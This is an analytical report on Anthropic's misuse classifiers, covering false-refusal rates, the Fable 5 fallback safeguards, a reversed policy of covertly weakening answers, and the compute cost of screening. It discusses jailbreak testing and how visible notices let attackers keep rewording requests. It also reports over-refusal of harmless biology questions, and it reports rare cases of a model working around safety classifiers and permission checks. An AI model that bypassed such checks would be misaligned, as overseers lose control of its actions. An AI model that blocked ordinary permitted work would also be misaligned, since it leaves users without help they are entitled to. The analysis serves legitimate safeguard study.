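Anthropic's published figures suggest that its newest classifier system refuses about a third fewer harmless requests than the revised pair of classifiers from 2025, when both are measured the same way. On that measure, it refuses slightly more than the system just before it. Cunningham and colleagues report a much larger drop from the 2025 pair, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those two rates were measured differently. All these rates apply only to classifiers for a narrow set of weapons questions. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much broader safeguards, and far more people ran into them.

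### The fall from 0.38% to 0.05%

Sharma and colleagues compared refusals with and without the classifiers on 5,000 sampled Claude.ai conversations. The classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. If, hypothetically, the model refused 100 conversations without the classifiers and 119 with them, the data would be consistent with any true increase from zero to almost one percentage point.

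The 0.05% comes from the month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and it is the share of queries that the new system would have blocked. Several differences make it hard to compare with the 0.38%:

- The 0.38% leaves out refusals that the model would have made anyway, while the 0.05% includes every flag.
- The older classifiers covered only chemical weapons. The newer ones also cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which gives them more to flag.
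- The 0.05% is a rate per query. A conversation of five queries would have a 0.25% chance of a block, which is already two-thirds of 0.38%.

The first two differences make the new system look worse than it is, and the last makes it look better.

Cunningham and colleagues also measured four of their own systems on live traffic, which allows a fairer comparison.

| System | Refusal rate | Refusals per million queries | Change from the previous system |
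|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of classifiers | 0.073% | 730 | |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 380 | −48% |
| Cascade | 0.036% | 360 | −5% |
| Probe and classifier | 0.050% | 500 | +39% |

Refusals fell by 32% from the first system to the last. The pair of classifiers in this table has the same basic design as the pair Sharma and colleagues tested, but its refusal rate is a fifth as high. Most of the headline fall is therefore the difference between two measurements of similar systems. Some of it may be a real improvement, since Anthropic retrained the classifiers and reset their thresholds. The rest could come from the small sample and the different ways of counting.

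The refusal rate changed little across the four systems partly because the researchers tried to hold it steady. They set the pair, the exchange classifier and the cascade's second stage to the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. With refusals roughly fixed, better classifiers used less compute and let fewer attacks succeed.

Refusals may have risen in the last system because it averages the two scores. A high probe score can therefore turn a borderline exchange into a refusal, and the probe tends to flag harmless science more often. A change in traffic could also explain some of the rise. A sample of 5,000 queries would contain only two or three refusals at a rate of either 0.036% or 0.050%. A test would need roughly 345,000 queries from each system to have an 80% chance of telling the two rates apart.

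Anthropic's researchers have also changed their view of how many refusals are acceptable. Sharma and colleagues concluded that their system was still viable for deployment with a 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the same rise, together with the compute overhead, had limited the system's viability. The largest fall in refusals came before either judgement, when Anthropic replaced a prototype that it had built to be as hard to break as possible and that refused about 44% of traffic.

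### Why Fable 5 launched with broad classifiers

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, it kept the existing weapons classifiers and added new ones for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model), and frontier AI development. When the cybersecurity, biology or distillation classifiers flagged a request, the system passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and told the user.

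Earlier classifiers had blocked only a small set of questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic said it was no longer sure this was enough. It worried about well-resourced groups using the model for dangerous research, and its tests showed that the underlying model could plan real laboratory work. In one test, the model predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and it beat specialised protein models built for such work. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

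Harmful and useful requests in biology can look almost identical. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the examples of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and captopril, a high blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic couldn't yet separate such cases reliably, so it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

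Fallback made this easier to accept because a weaker answer is less of a problem for users than a refusal, so a developer can block more harmless requests before the product becomes unusable. Anthropic also had evidence that the broad classifiers were hard to break. An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours, and one outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner used 30 public jailbreak techniques. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief testing.

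Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the rate could be much higher for some users. If 4% of sessions touched on biology, chemistry or hacking and the system diverted all of them, the overall rate would still be under 5%, even though a biologist would almost never get an answer from Fable 5.

Some of the blocked questions were very basic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered a downgrade. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 answered the same question normally. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier, or the question may have scored close to the threshold. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* relays a bug report from Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at a Gates Foundation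 institute, about fallbacks. The article's headline is misleading because the 5% covers all fallbacks.

People inside Anthropic also expected complaints. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined the company the month before, as calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

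### The hidden limits on AI development

The classifier for frontier AI development affected few requests but caused the strongest protest. Anthropic designed it to stop people from using Fable 5 to build rival models, for instance by asking for help with training infrastructure or AI chip design. In the original version, Fable 5 still answered these requests, but the system deliberately weakened the answers without telling users. Anthropic later described the method as changing the model's capabilities while it ran. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures.

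Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, which is less than the 0.05% of queries its published weapons classifiers would refuse. Critics objected mainly to the policy itself rather than the number of requests affected. According to Goldman, Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, argued that the limits would also hold back people building AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research.

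Understanding AI reports that critics also worried academics could no longer test the model properly. If a model does badly on a machine learning task, a researcher needs to know whether it lacks the skill or the system has suppressed it. Researchers can tell which when the fallback is visible, but if it is hidden they have reason to doubt every poor result, including results on tasks the safeguard didn't affect.

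Anthropic reversed the policy late on 10 June. Flagged requests about AI development would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as those about hacking and biology already did. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said a visible safeguard takes time to build because attackers can probe it, so it has to be robust, while an invisible one could be aimed more narrowly and shipped quickly with very few false positives. It called choosing the invisible safeguard the wrong trade-off and apologised.

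Anthropic's ClaudeDevs account, quoted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, warned that making the safeguards visible would cause more false positives until the classifiers improved. An attacker who sees a notice after each failed attempt can keep rewording the request until no notice appears. Without notices, the attacker has to judge from the answer alone whether an attempt worked, which is much harder. A developer that shows notices therefore has to block requests that resemble the dangerous ones, and some of those are harmless.

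The same secrecy makes it hard to check the claim that the hidden version had very few false positives, because someone who received a weakened answer to a harmless question had no reason to report it. With visible fallbacks, users can contest a decision through a feedback command, a thumbs-down button or an appeal form, and Anthropic says it uses their reports to tune the classifiers.

### The August rewrite of the biology classifier

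Anthropic shipped a narrower biology classifier on 7 August, 59 days after launch. In Anthropic's own testing, the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products.

Its staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. They then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

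Anthropic divides biology requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless, and clearly harmless. It blocks some of the very likely harmless requests as a safety margin. This margin was very wide at launch. The update narrowed it, so users can now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or help with a biology course, and doctors and nurses can use it for more clinical tasks.

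Dual-use requests, such as those about virology, toxicology and molecular design, still trigger a fallback. Anthropic says Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The 85% mostly reflects fewer fallbacks for patients, students and clinicians, and virologists may have noticed little change.

The drop in total fallbacks depends on what share of them were about biology. If half were, an 85% cut in biology fallbacks would lower the total by about 43%. If a quarter were, the total would fall by about 21%.

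The cut in fallbacks also has two causes. Anthropic made the classifier better at telling similar requests apart, and it decided to allow requests that it had previously chosen to block. The second change would have reduced fallbacks even if the classifier had become no more accurate. Anthropic says the new version still "generally" catches dangerous content, but a comparison of how much each version catches would be stronger evidence.

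### What a switch costs the user

Anthropic said at launch that the effect of a flag depends on the product. In its apps, the request goes automatically to an Opus model and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal by default, with a code giving the reason, unless they opt in to automatic fallback or write their own. Without a fallback, a refusal can halt a program that has been working for hours.

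A fallback also uses extra compute, because the replacement model can't reuse the first model's cached computation and has to reprocess the whole conversation from the start. In a long session, that could delay the answer noticeably.

The loss of quality depends on how often the system falls back and how much worse the replacement is:

average loss = share of tasks that fall back × (Fable's score on those tasks − the score after the switch)

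Claude Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 without the extra safeguards, so the gap between their scores is an estimate of this loss. Anthropic also released the next version, on 1 September, both with and without the extra safeguards, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has scores for both pairs on a newer test. In the table, SWE-bench tests repairs to real software, OSWorld tests tasks on a computer desktop, and Terminal-Bench tests work at a command line.

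| Test | With extra safeguards | Without them | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | 95.0% | 95.5% | 0.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | 80.0% | 80.3% | 0.3 |
| OSWorld-Verified (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | 84.3% | 88.0% | 3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | 42% | 45% | 3 |
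| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1) | 55.8% | 60.9% | 5.1 |

The safeguards barely reduce performance on ordinary programming. They reduce it more on Terminal-Bench because some of its tasks resemble security work or involve biology. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on version 2.1, the system switched to Opus 4.8 for the rest of the task.

Opus 4.8 scores 82.7% on that test by itself, 5.3 points below Mythos 5. If the diverted trials had gone as well as Opus 4.8's average and the others as well as Mythos 5's, Fable 5 would have scored 86.9%. It scored 84.3%, which implies that about 70% of the diverted trials succeeded. The diverted tasks may be harder than average, or Opus 4.8 may do worse when it takes over work that another model started. The gap could also be due to chance, because each model ran only a few hundred trials and each score has a standard error of more than 1.5 points.

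The loss matters more when the guarded model is far ahead of its replacement. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 beats Claude Opus 5 by 8.6 points, while Fable 5.1 beats it by only 3.5, so the extra safeguards remove about three-fifths of the new model's lead. Anthropic limited this effect in biology by replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the fallback. Opus 5 is a stronger general model, but Anthropic considers it less capable of dangerous biology. Requests about hacking still go to Opus 4.8.

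Anthropic found that Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently on all the company's tests of hacking ability, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like the older Opus 4.8 on them. Anthropic treats this as evidence that the safeguards work. But legitimate security researchers whose requests look like those tests also lose almost all of the newer model's advantage.

Scoring rules can make the performance loss from safeguards look larger. On OSWorld 2.0, a harder version of the desktop test, Anthropic gave Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 zero for any task on which the safeguards intervened. Fable 5 scored 72.9%, below Opus 5's 75.4%, and the zeros may explain part of the gap. On AutomationBench, blocked tasks counted as zero for Fable 5, while a weaker model finished them for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%, up from Fable 5's 17.1%, but this increase probably overstates how much the model itself improved.

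Similarly, the fall in Fable 5's GPQA Diamond accuracy from 93.18% to 55.56%, described earlier, would fit a test that counted blocked questions as wrong. If so, the safeguards blocked about 40% of the questions the model would have answered correctly.

Anthropic left out some tests, including ProgramBench, in which a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form (the version a computer runs) without seeing the source code. The launch classifiers blocked the core task because attackers use similar methods to study software, so Anthropic published no separate score for Fable 5.

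By September it was running the test on Fable 5.1 with the classifiers on and Opus 5 as the replacement. In its trials with teams of AI agents, Opus 5 completed at least one turn in 72% of attempts, but less than 1% of all turns. A 1% chance of a switch on each turn would produce that pattern in attempts of about 130 turns. The safeguard therefore seems much more disruptive when measured by interrupted tasks than by interrupted turns. For a long automated task, the most important factor is whether the work can continue after each interruption.

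Switching can also change how the assistant behaves. Anthropic ran about 720 automated investigations per model with its safeguards on, each generally containing many simulated conversations, and found that falling back to an older model caused slight declines on several measures of good behaviour. The older models behaved less well than Fable 5.1, though they were also less able to help with serious harm. In internal use without the public safeguards, Anthropic found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. These and a few related problems appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

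### Fable 5.1 and later versions

Anthropic expected Fable 5.1 to produce significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from.

Anthropic's new cybersecurity classifiers caught every type of harmful example in the company's main coverage test. To test them on harmless work, Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and asked a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions, such as those fixing known flaws or responding to an attack. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

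This is better evidence than the biology figure because it covers both kinds of mistake, though each test has a weakness. A test in which the classifier catches everything can't show whether one version is more robust than another. The defensive sessions came from people using older models, and another model judged which were harmless. If that model was reluctant to label borderline sessions harmless, the sample would contain mostly easy cases and understate how often real defenders are blocked.

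Fable 5.1 is still more likely than Opus 5 to trigger its safeguards because Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin. Anthropic did this because the model is better at hacking, so a missed attack could do more harm. A developer that sets margins this way will tighten its safeguards whenever a model gains dangerous skills, and can relax them as its classifiers improve. False refusals can therefore rise at a launch even when the classifiers are better than the previous ones. For biology, Anthropic kept the safeguards it had deployed with Fable 5.

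The next version, Fable 5.2, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing. This can't simply be combined with the 85% cut from August, which covered only biology and compared two classifiers on Fable 5. If both reductions applied in full to biology requests and nothing else changed, about 7% of the launch level would remain. The same calculation isn't possible for cybersecurity because there is no single published percentage for the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

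Better classifiers can't prevent false refusals for virologists or security testers whose ordinary work requires the kind of help Anthropic wants to block, so the company relies on verifying who they are. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers versions of Claude with looser biology safeguards, including Mythos 5.1. In September, Anthropic planned to add Mythos 5.1 to a similar programme for cybersecurity "in the near future". Until then, it recommended that security professionals blocked by Fable 5.1 apply to that programme and use Opus 5.

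## Cumulative deployment or targeted engineering

In under a year, Anthropic went from a pair of classifiers to a probe-based system that uses 3.5% as much compute. One explanation is that Anthropic got better at screening traffic by screening more of it, just as factories often make things more cheaply as their total output grows. The other is that its researchers made a few design changes that would have worked on almost any amount of traffic.

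The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If use itself lowers overhead, overhead should keep falling as long as people keep using the models, and large developers have an advantage that small ones can't copy. If design changes lower it, the reductions come at irregular intervals, and anyone who reads the paper can try to reproduce them.

### The experience curve

Economists write the first explanation as an experience curve:

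cost = C₀ × Q^(−b)

Q is the cumulative number of units produced, C₀ is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the saving per doubling, called the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−b). When b is 0.32, the learning rate is about 20%, a common rule of thumb in manufacturing. At that rate, a product that cost $100 after 1,000 units would cost $80 after 2,000 and $64 after 4,000. For a misuse safeguard, the natural unit is an exchange that the classifiers have checked.

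Economists estimate b by plotting the logarithm of cost against the logarithm of cumulative output and measuring the slope. The method began in manufacturing, and modellers later used it to predict the cost of energy technologies. *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (Nordhaus, 2014) criticises this use because the slope can't separate learning from technical progress that would have happened anyway.

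Suppose that cost falls for both reasons:

log cost = a − b × log Q − h × t

Here *t* is time, *a* is a constant, and *h* is the rate of progress that has nothing to do with output. If cumulative output grows at a steady rate *g*, then log Q is *g* × *t* plus a constant. Substituting for *t* gives:

log cost = a′ − (b + h ÷ g) × log Q

The regression therefore estimates b + h ÷ g instead of b. Adding time as a separate variable doesn't help, because log Q rises linearly with time and the regression can't separate their effects.

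Suppose cumulative output doubles every year, and engineers cut costs by 20% a year using ideas that don't depend on output. The data will fit an experience curve with a 20% learning rate perfectly, though the true rate is zero. If the true rate were 10%, with the same engineering gains, costs would fall by 28% a year and the estimated rate would be 28%. Causation can also run the other way, since people buy more of something when it gets cheaper.

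Economists can separate the two effects when output changes for reasons unrelated to cost. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) treats the Second World War as a natural experiment of this kind, because governments ordered more weapons to fight the war, whether or not weapons had become cheaper. There is no comparable case yet for AI safeguards. The nearest equivalent would be two developers running the same design on very different amounts of traffic and publishing their costs.

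### Testing the compute series

Cunningham and colleagues give the compute of their four systems as 100, 150, 27.8 and 3.5, with the older pair of classifiers set at 100. They don't say how much traffic each system had checked, so there is no Q to put in a regression. It is still possible to work out how much Q would have had to grow. At a 20% learning rate, the number of doublings needed is:

log(28.6) ÷ log(1 ÷ 0.8) = 15.0

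Fifteen doublings is growth of about 33,000-fold. The table shows the learning rate that other amounts of growth would imply.

| Growth in cumulative traffic | Doublings | Learning rate needed for a 28.6-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 64% |
| 100-fold | 6.6 | 40% |
| 1,000-fold | 10.0 | 29% |
| 33,000-fold | 15.0 | 20% |

The implied learning rate depends on where the count of cumulative traffic begins. If traffic had been constant, the cumulative total after a year would be 365 times the first day's, which implies a high but not absurd learning rate of 33%. But counting from the first day assumes that costs were falling from then on. A fixed classifier running on fixed software costs about as much in its sixth month as in its first week, so the count should probably start from the traffic Anthropic had checked when it replaced the older pair. Growth since then would have been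 much smaller.

The shape of the series is better evidence than the total, because it doesn't depend on the starting point.

| Step | Change in compute | Growth in cumulative traffic needed at a 20% learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pair to exchange classifier | 50% rise | None would produce a rise |
| Exchange classifier to cascade | 5.4-fold fall | About 190-fold |
| Cascade to probe and classifier | 7.9-fold fall | About 620-fold |

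An experience curve slopes down everywhere, but this series rises before it falls. Real cost data are noisy, so one rise wouldn't normally count for much, but this one happened because Anthropic chose a design with higher overhead to stop two kinds of attack. The falls also happened when the design changed. For an experience curve to explain them, cumulative traffic would have had to grow more than 100,000-fold between the exchange classifier and the end of 2025 (the product of the last two rows).

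Four data points from one company can't rule out some learning from use, but they make it very unlikely that ordinary learning of this kind explains most of the fall in overhead.

### Which changes saved the compute

Compute fell 42.9-fold from the exchange classifier, which used the most compute in the series. This is the source of the "40x" in Cunningham and colleagues' abstract. The older pair is a more natural baseline for judging progress over the whole period, because the exchange classifier was the researchers' own temporary choice.

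The peak is a more useful starting point for dividing the credit, because every later change reduced the overhead. These reductions multiply, so the fairest way to divide the credit is by logarithms, which give a change that halves the overhead the same credit whether it comes early or late.

| Change | Fall in compute | Share of the saving, by logarithms | Share of the saving, by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
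| Newer classifier model and software | 3-fold | 29% | 68% |
| Cascade | 1.8-fold | 16% | 15% |
| Probe in place of the first-stage classifier | 7.9-fold | 55% | 17% |

Measured by subtraction, the newer model accounts for most of the reduction only because it comes first in the table, when there was more compute to remove. The same threefold improvement applied last would have saved 7 points instead of 100.

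Of the probe's 55% share of the saving, about 39 percentage points come from removing the first-stage classifier's overhead, and the other 16 come from the fall in the escalation rate from 10% to 5.5%. A probe needs a second stage to escalate to, so it is reasonable to treat the cascade and the probe as one architectural change that accounts for 71% of the saving.

The split between the newer model and the cascade is less certain. The published escalation rates fit better if the new classifier used 2.4 times less compute than the old one, not 3 times less. Then the newer model's share drops to 23% and the cascade's rises to 22%, while the probe's stays the same.

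### Savings from general progress

Much of the newer model's share of the saving came from work unrelated to safeguards. Anthropic developed Claude Haiku 4.5 as a product, and the safeguards team fine-tuned it into a classifier. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the saving partly to changes in the model's architecture and partly to improvements in the software that runs it, but they do not say how much each contributed.

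Anthropic's list price per million input tokens rose from $0.80 for Haiku 3.5 to $1 for Haiku 4.5. An estimate of the classifier's cost from list prices would therefore have shown a 25% rise, whereas the researchers recorded a threefold fall. Either most of the saving came from the software around the classifier, or Anthropic's prices don't follow its compute closely.

Learning from use is most plausible here. Engineers who run a service every day find and remove waste. At a 20% learning rate, a threefold fall requires cumulative traffic to grow only about 30-fold, which could happen to a fast-growing product. But even if all of this saving came from use, it would explain less than a third of the total.

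Cheaper chips explain almost none of the fall in overhead, because the safeguard and the guarded model run on the same kind of hardware. A chip that halves the cost of running each does not change the overhead as a percentage. Hardware would matter only if it reduced the costs of small and large models by different proportions.

The biggest saving came from linear probes, which researchers were already publishing on in 2016. Sharma and colleagues noted in January 2025 that their generated training data could also be used to train probes. Anthropic then refined probes in offline experiments, which produced the smoothing and weighted loss that made them accurate enough. This work required researchers with access to the guarded model's activations, which a developer has from the day it trains the model, but it did not require a large number of customers.

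### From 23.7% to roughly 1%

Anthropic compares the 23.7% overhead of its first system with the "~1%" of its newest, but the newest system guards a model whose list price is five times that of the model the first one guarded.

The paper behind the newer system doesn't settle the matter. Cunningham and colleagues give only relative compute, in the appendices as well as the main text, and the 1% appears in Anthropic's summary without a calculation. There are at least three ways to estimate the overhead:

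| Method | On Opus 4 | On a model at Sonnet's price |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure, scaled by list price for Sonnet | about 1% | about 5% |
| 3.5% of the original 23.7% | 0.17% | 0.8% |
| Haiku 4.5 at list price, on 5.5% of traffic | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The estimates differ by a factor of six, and the published figures conflict if taken literally. If the new system adds 1% to Opus 4's compute and uses 3.5% of the older pair's compute, the older pair would have added about 29% to Opus 4's compute. That is more than it was supposed to add to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, a much cheaper model.

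One possible reason is that the 23.7% estimate was too low. Sharma and colleagues calculated it from token counts and list prices, assuming that the server processes the fixed instructions only once and that the output classifier reads each answer once, at the end, instead of as it streams. Real systems do more work than this. Based on token counts, the exchange classifier should have used about 3% more compute than the pair, but it used 50% more.

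Another possibility is that Opus 4 uses less than five times as much compute as Sonnet, and its price includes a larger profit margin. A simpler explanation is that someone multiplied 23.7% by 3.5%, got 0.8%, and rounded it to 1%. That calculation would ignore Opus 4's higher price, so the true overhead on Opus 4 would be lower than Anthropic claims. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

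On a model at Sonnet's price, then, overhead fell from 23.7% to between 0.8% and 5%, a 5- to 29-fold reduction. The relative series is more reliable because it compares classifiers with classifiers, but it isn't perfectly controlled. The older pair guarded Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems guarded Opus 4, and the last guarded Sonnet 4.5. If people have longer conversations with one model than another, the classifiers have more to read. The researchers don't say whether they adjusted for this.

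### What live use contributed

Anthropic's largest early reduction in refusals did not require deployment to customers. The prototype that red-teamers attacked refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues applied a revised training method to the same set of rules and cut the false-positive rate to about 1.74%, a 25-fold fall. The revised version also let fewer attacks through, but the test used stored attacks aimed at the prototype, so it was easier than facing people trying to break the revised version.

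The training data came mainly from Anthropic's own models and from contractors, with little from customers' conversations. The researchers found that classifiers trained on more data caught more attacks, but a developer with enough compute can generate more data. Cunningham and colleagues used the same training pipeline a year later. They propose training data that better represents production traffic for future work, which suggests that learning from live use could still improve the classifiers.

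Anthropic used live traffic mainly for measurement. For most of the later comparison, it took refusal rates from each system's first week of live traffic. The shadow deployment also provided a reliable escalation rate, which was higher than the offline tests had suggested.

Red-teaming contributed more to the design. Attackers found the disguises that led Anthropic to adopt the exchange classifier, and their stored attempts became test data for the probe. In the first bug bounty, one participant appeared to have a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone is unlikely to reveal such a fault.

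Whether this counts as learning from deployment depends on the definition. The attackers worked on live systems, but Anthropic recruited and paid them ($95,000 in the first programme), and could have done so with very few customers. The four later campaigns involved about 1.7 million queries, a tiny number compared with a popular chatbot's traffic. Red-teaming is closer to research spending than to accumulated output, and its first effect was to increase compute by half.

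### The Fable 5 rewrite

The August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier is the best example of learning from use. Anthropic released the model, users complained about blocked questions, and 59 days later the company shipped a classifier that caused about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in the company's tests.

By Anthropic's account, fallbacks fell when a retrained classifier replaced the old one, rather than declining smoothly as traffic built up. An ordinary experience curve also fits the 85% fall by day 59, but any two points fit some curve, so the fit is weak evidence that cumulative deployment caused the decline. If daily traffic was constant, cumulative traffic on day 59 was 59 times the first day's, which implies a learning rate of 28%. Measured from the end of the first week, the implied rate is 46%.

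The starting point matters more than the curve, because a safeguard that is deliberately strict initially has a lot of room to improve. Part of the 85% came from Anthropic's decision to narrow its safety margin.

Much of the feedback that guided the rewrite came from the experts Anthropic consulted, who could have given it before launch. Anthropic estimated, though, that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The rewrite took several weeks, which is consistent with that estimate.

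User reports probably helped in choosing which harmless questions to allow first. They would have been less helpful for drawing the boundary, since the classifier blocked almost every biology question and it was obvious without complaints that Fable 5 wouldn't explain a blood test. Complaints become more informative as a classifier gets more precise, because each one then points to a specific mistake. If so, learning from use could play a larger part in the next round of improvements than it did in this one.

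The launch clearly put Anthropic under commercial pressure. Many biologists, doctors and students couldn't use its product properly, and a competitor could have offered them a less restricted one. Such pressure explains why a company assigns engineers to a problem, and it doesn't depend on how many requests the classifier has already checked.

### Prices of commercial guardrails

Prices charged by companies that sell safeguards are a second series to test. AWS sells Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters that customers can put around the models they use, and charges per text unit of up to 1,000 characters. AWS announced a large price cut from 1 December 2024 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024). The earlier prices in this table are calculated from the percentages in that announcement, and the August 2026 prices come from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*.

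| Price per 1,000 text units | Content filters | Denied topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2024 | $0.75 | $1.00 |
| From December 2024 | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| August 2026 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

Content filters look for broad categories of harm, and denied topics are subjects that the customer chooses to block. At a 20% learning rate, cumulative use would have to grow about 150-fold to explain the price cut for content filters and about 360-fold to explain the cut for denied topics. Two products on separate learning curves would be unlikely to reach the same round price on the same day. This looks like a pricing decision, although AWS may have been passing on accumulated savings. The announcement gives no technical reason.

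The price then stayed the same for at least 20 months. If cumulative use grew tenfold over that period, a 20% learning rate would have cut the cost by about half, to roughly $0.07. AWS may have kept the saving as profit, or the cost may not have fallen.

In June 2025, AWS added a Standard tier that understands context better, handles misspellings and supports up to 60 languages, according to *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025). If customers get the better filter for the same price, the price per unit of protection has fallen even though the list price hasn't. AWS's pricing example doesn't specify which tier it uses.

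Other prices are further evidence that the charge per text unit is a poor guide to compute. *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists the older tier of filters at about €0.26 per 1,000 text units in AWS's separate European cloud, well above the $0.15 charged elsewhere for the same filters. In AWS's example of a customer support chatbot with 200-character questions and 1,500-character answers, running both filters on one exchange costs $0.0009. AWS also sells access to a reasoning model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, at $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. At four characters per token, having this model check the same exchange against a 500-token policy, with 300 tokens of reasoning, would cost about $0.00012, or one-seventh as much. A filter that writes no reasoning should need less compute than that, so most of the $0.0009 probably pays for things other than compute.

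In the same example, the filters' overhead can grow even if their price stays constant. The table compares the cost of the two filters with the cost of generating the answer, using AWS's 2026 prices for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. The last column shows what the overhead would have been without the 2024 cut.

| Guarded model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Filters as a share of the model's cost | At the prices before December 2024 |
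|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.50 / $33.00 | 7% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.20 / $13.20 | 18% | 104% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.22 / $1.32 | 178% | 1,038% |

A company that uses the cheapest of these models would pay more for the filters than for the answers. As cheap models improve and customers move to them, a fixed-price safeguard takes up a larger share of the bill. This is less of a problem for a developer that reuses the guarded model's activations, because the first stage of its safeguard shrinks with the model.

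These prices neither confirm nor rule out an experience curve. Like Anthropic's series, they changed in a single step and then stayed flat for a long time.

### When models become more dangerous

An experience curve assumes that the product stays the same while its cost falls. Misuse safeguards violate this assumption because developers require them to do more as models become more capable. A check in early 2025 covered only chemical weapons, while one in 2026 may cover hacking and most of biology.

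Wider coverage brings more false refusals. Using the same method for both, Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points with the chemical weapons rules, while the false-positive rate was 1.74% with the broader rules. The two rates may have been counted slightly differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain a more than fourfold gap. Fable 5's launch was a much larger step in the same direction. The pressure to widen coverage continues after a launch, as when Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider cybersecurity margin because the model is better at hacking.

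Compute can rise for the same reason, even if the engineering has not become worse. With a probe as the first stage, compute is roughly proportional to the escalation rate. If covering more subjects raised that rate from 5.5% to 20%, compute would rise 3.6-fold, undoing more than half of the probe's reduction on a log scale. Compute would also rise if a developer decided that a more capable model needed a larger second-stage classifier, since larger classifiers catch more attacks.

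OpenAI's figures may show the same thing, though they don't form a series. In 2026 the company added monitoring of its own agents to the safety reasoning it already ran. The monitoring protects against a different danger, which OpenAI's earlier models posed to a lesser degree. It therefore adds to the total overhead, but the increase doesn't show whether the overhead of safety reasoning fell.

The experience curve fits no better when overhead is adjusted for the level of protection. A defender of the curve could reasonably argue that overhead would fall steadily if protection were held constant, and that rising demands for protection hide this. Anthropic's red-teaming gives some support to including protection in the measure, since the newest system had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities and also used the least compute. But the adjustment makes the fall in overhead larger, and an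 ordinary learning rate already explains too little of it. The fall also still happens in steps, because each improvement arrived with a new design.

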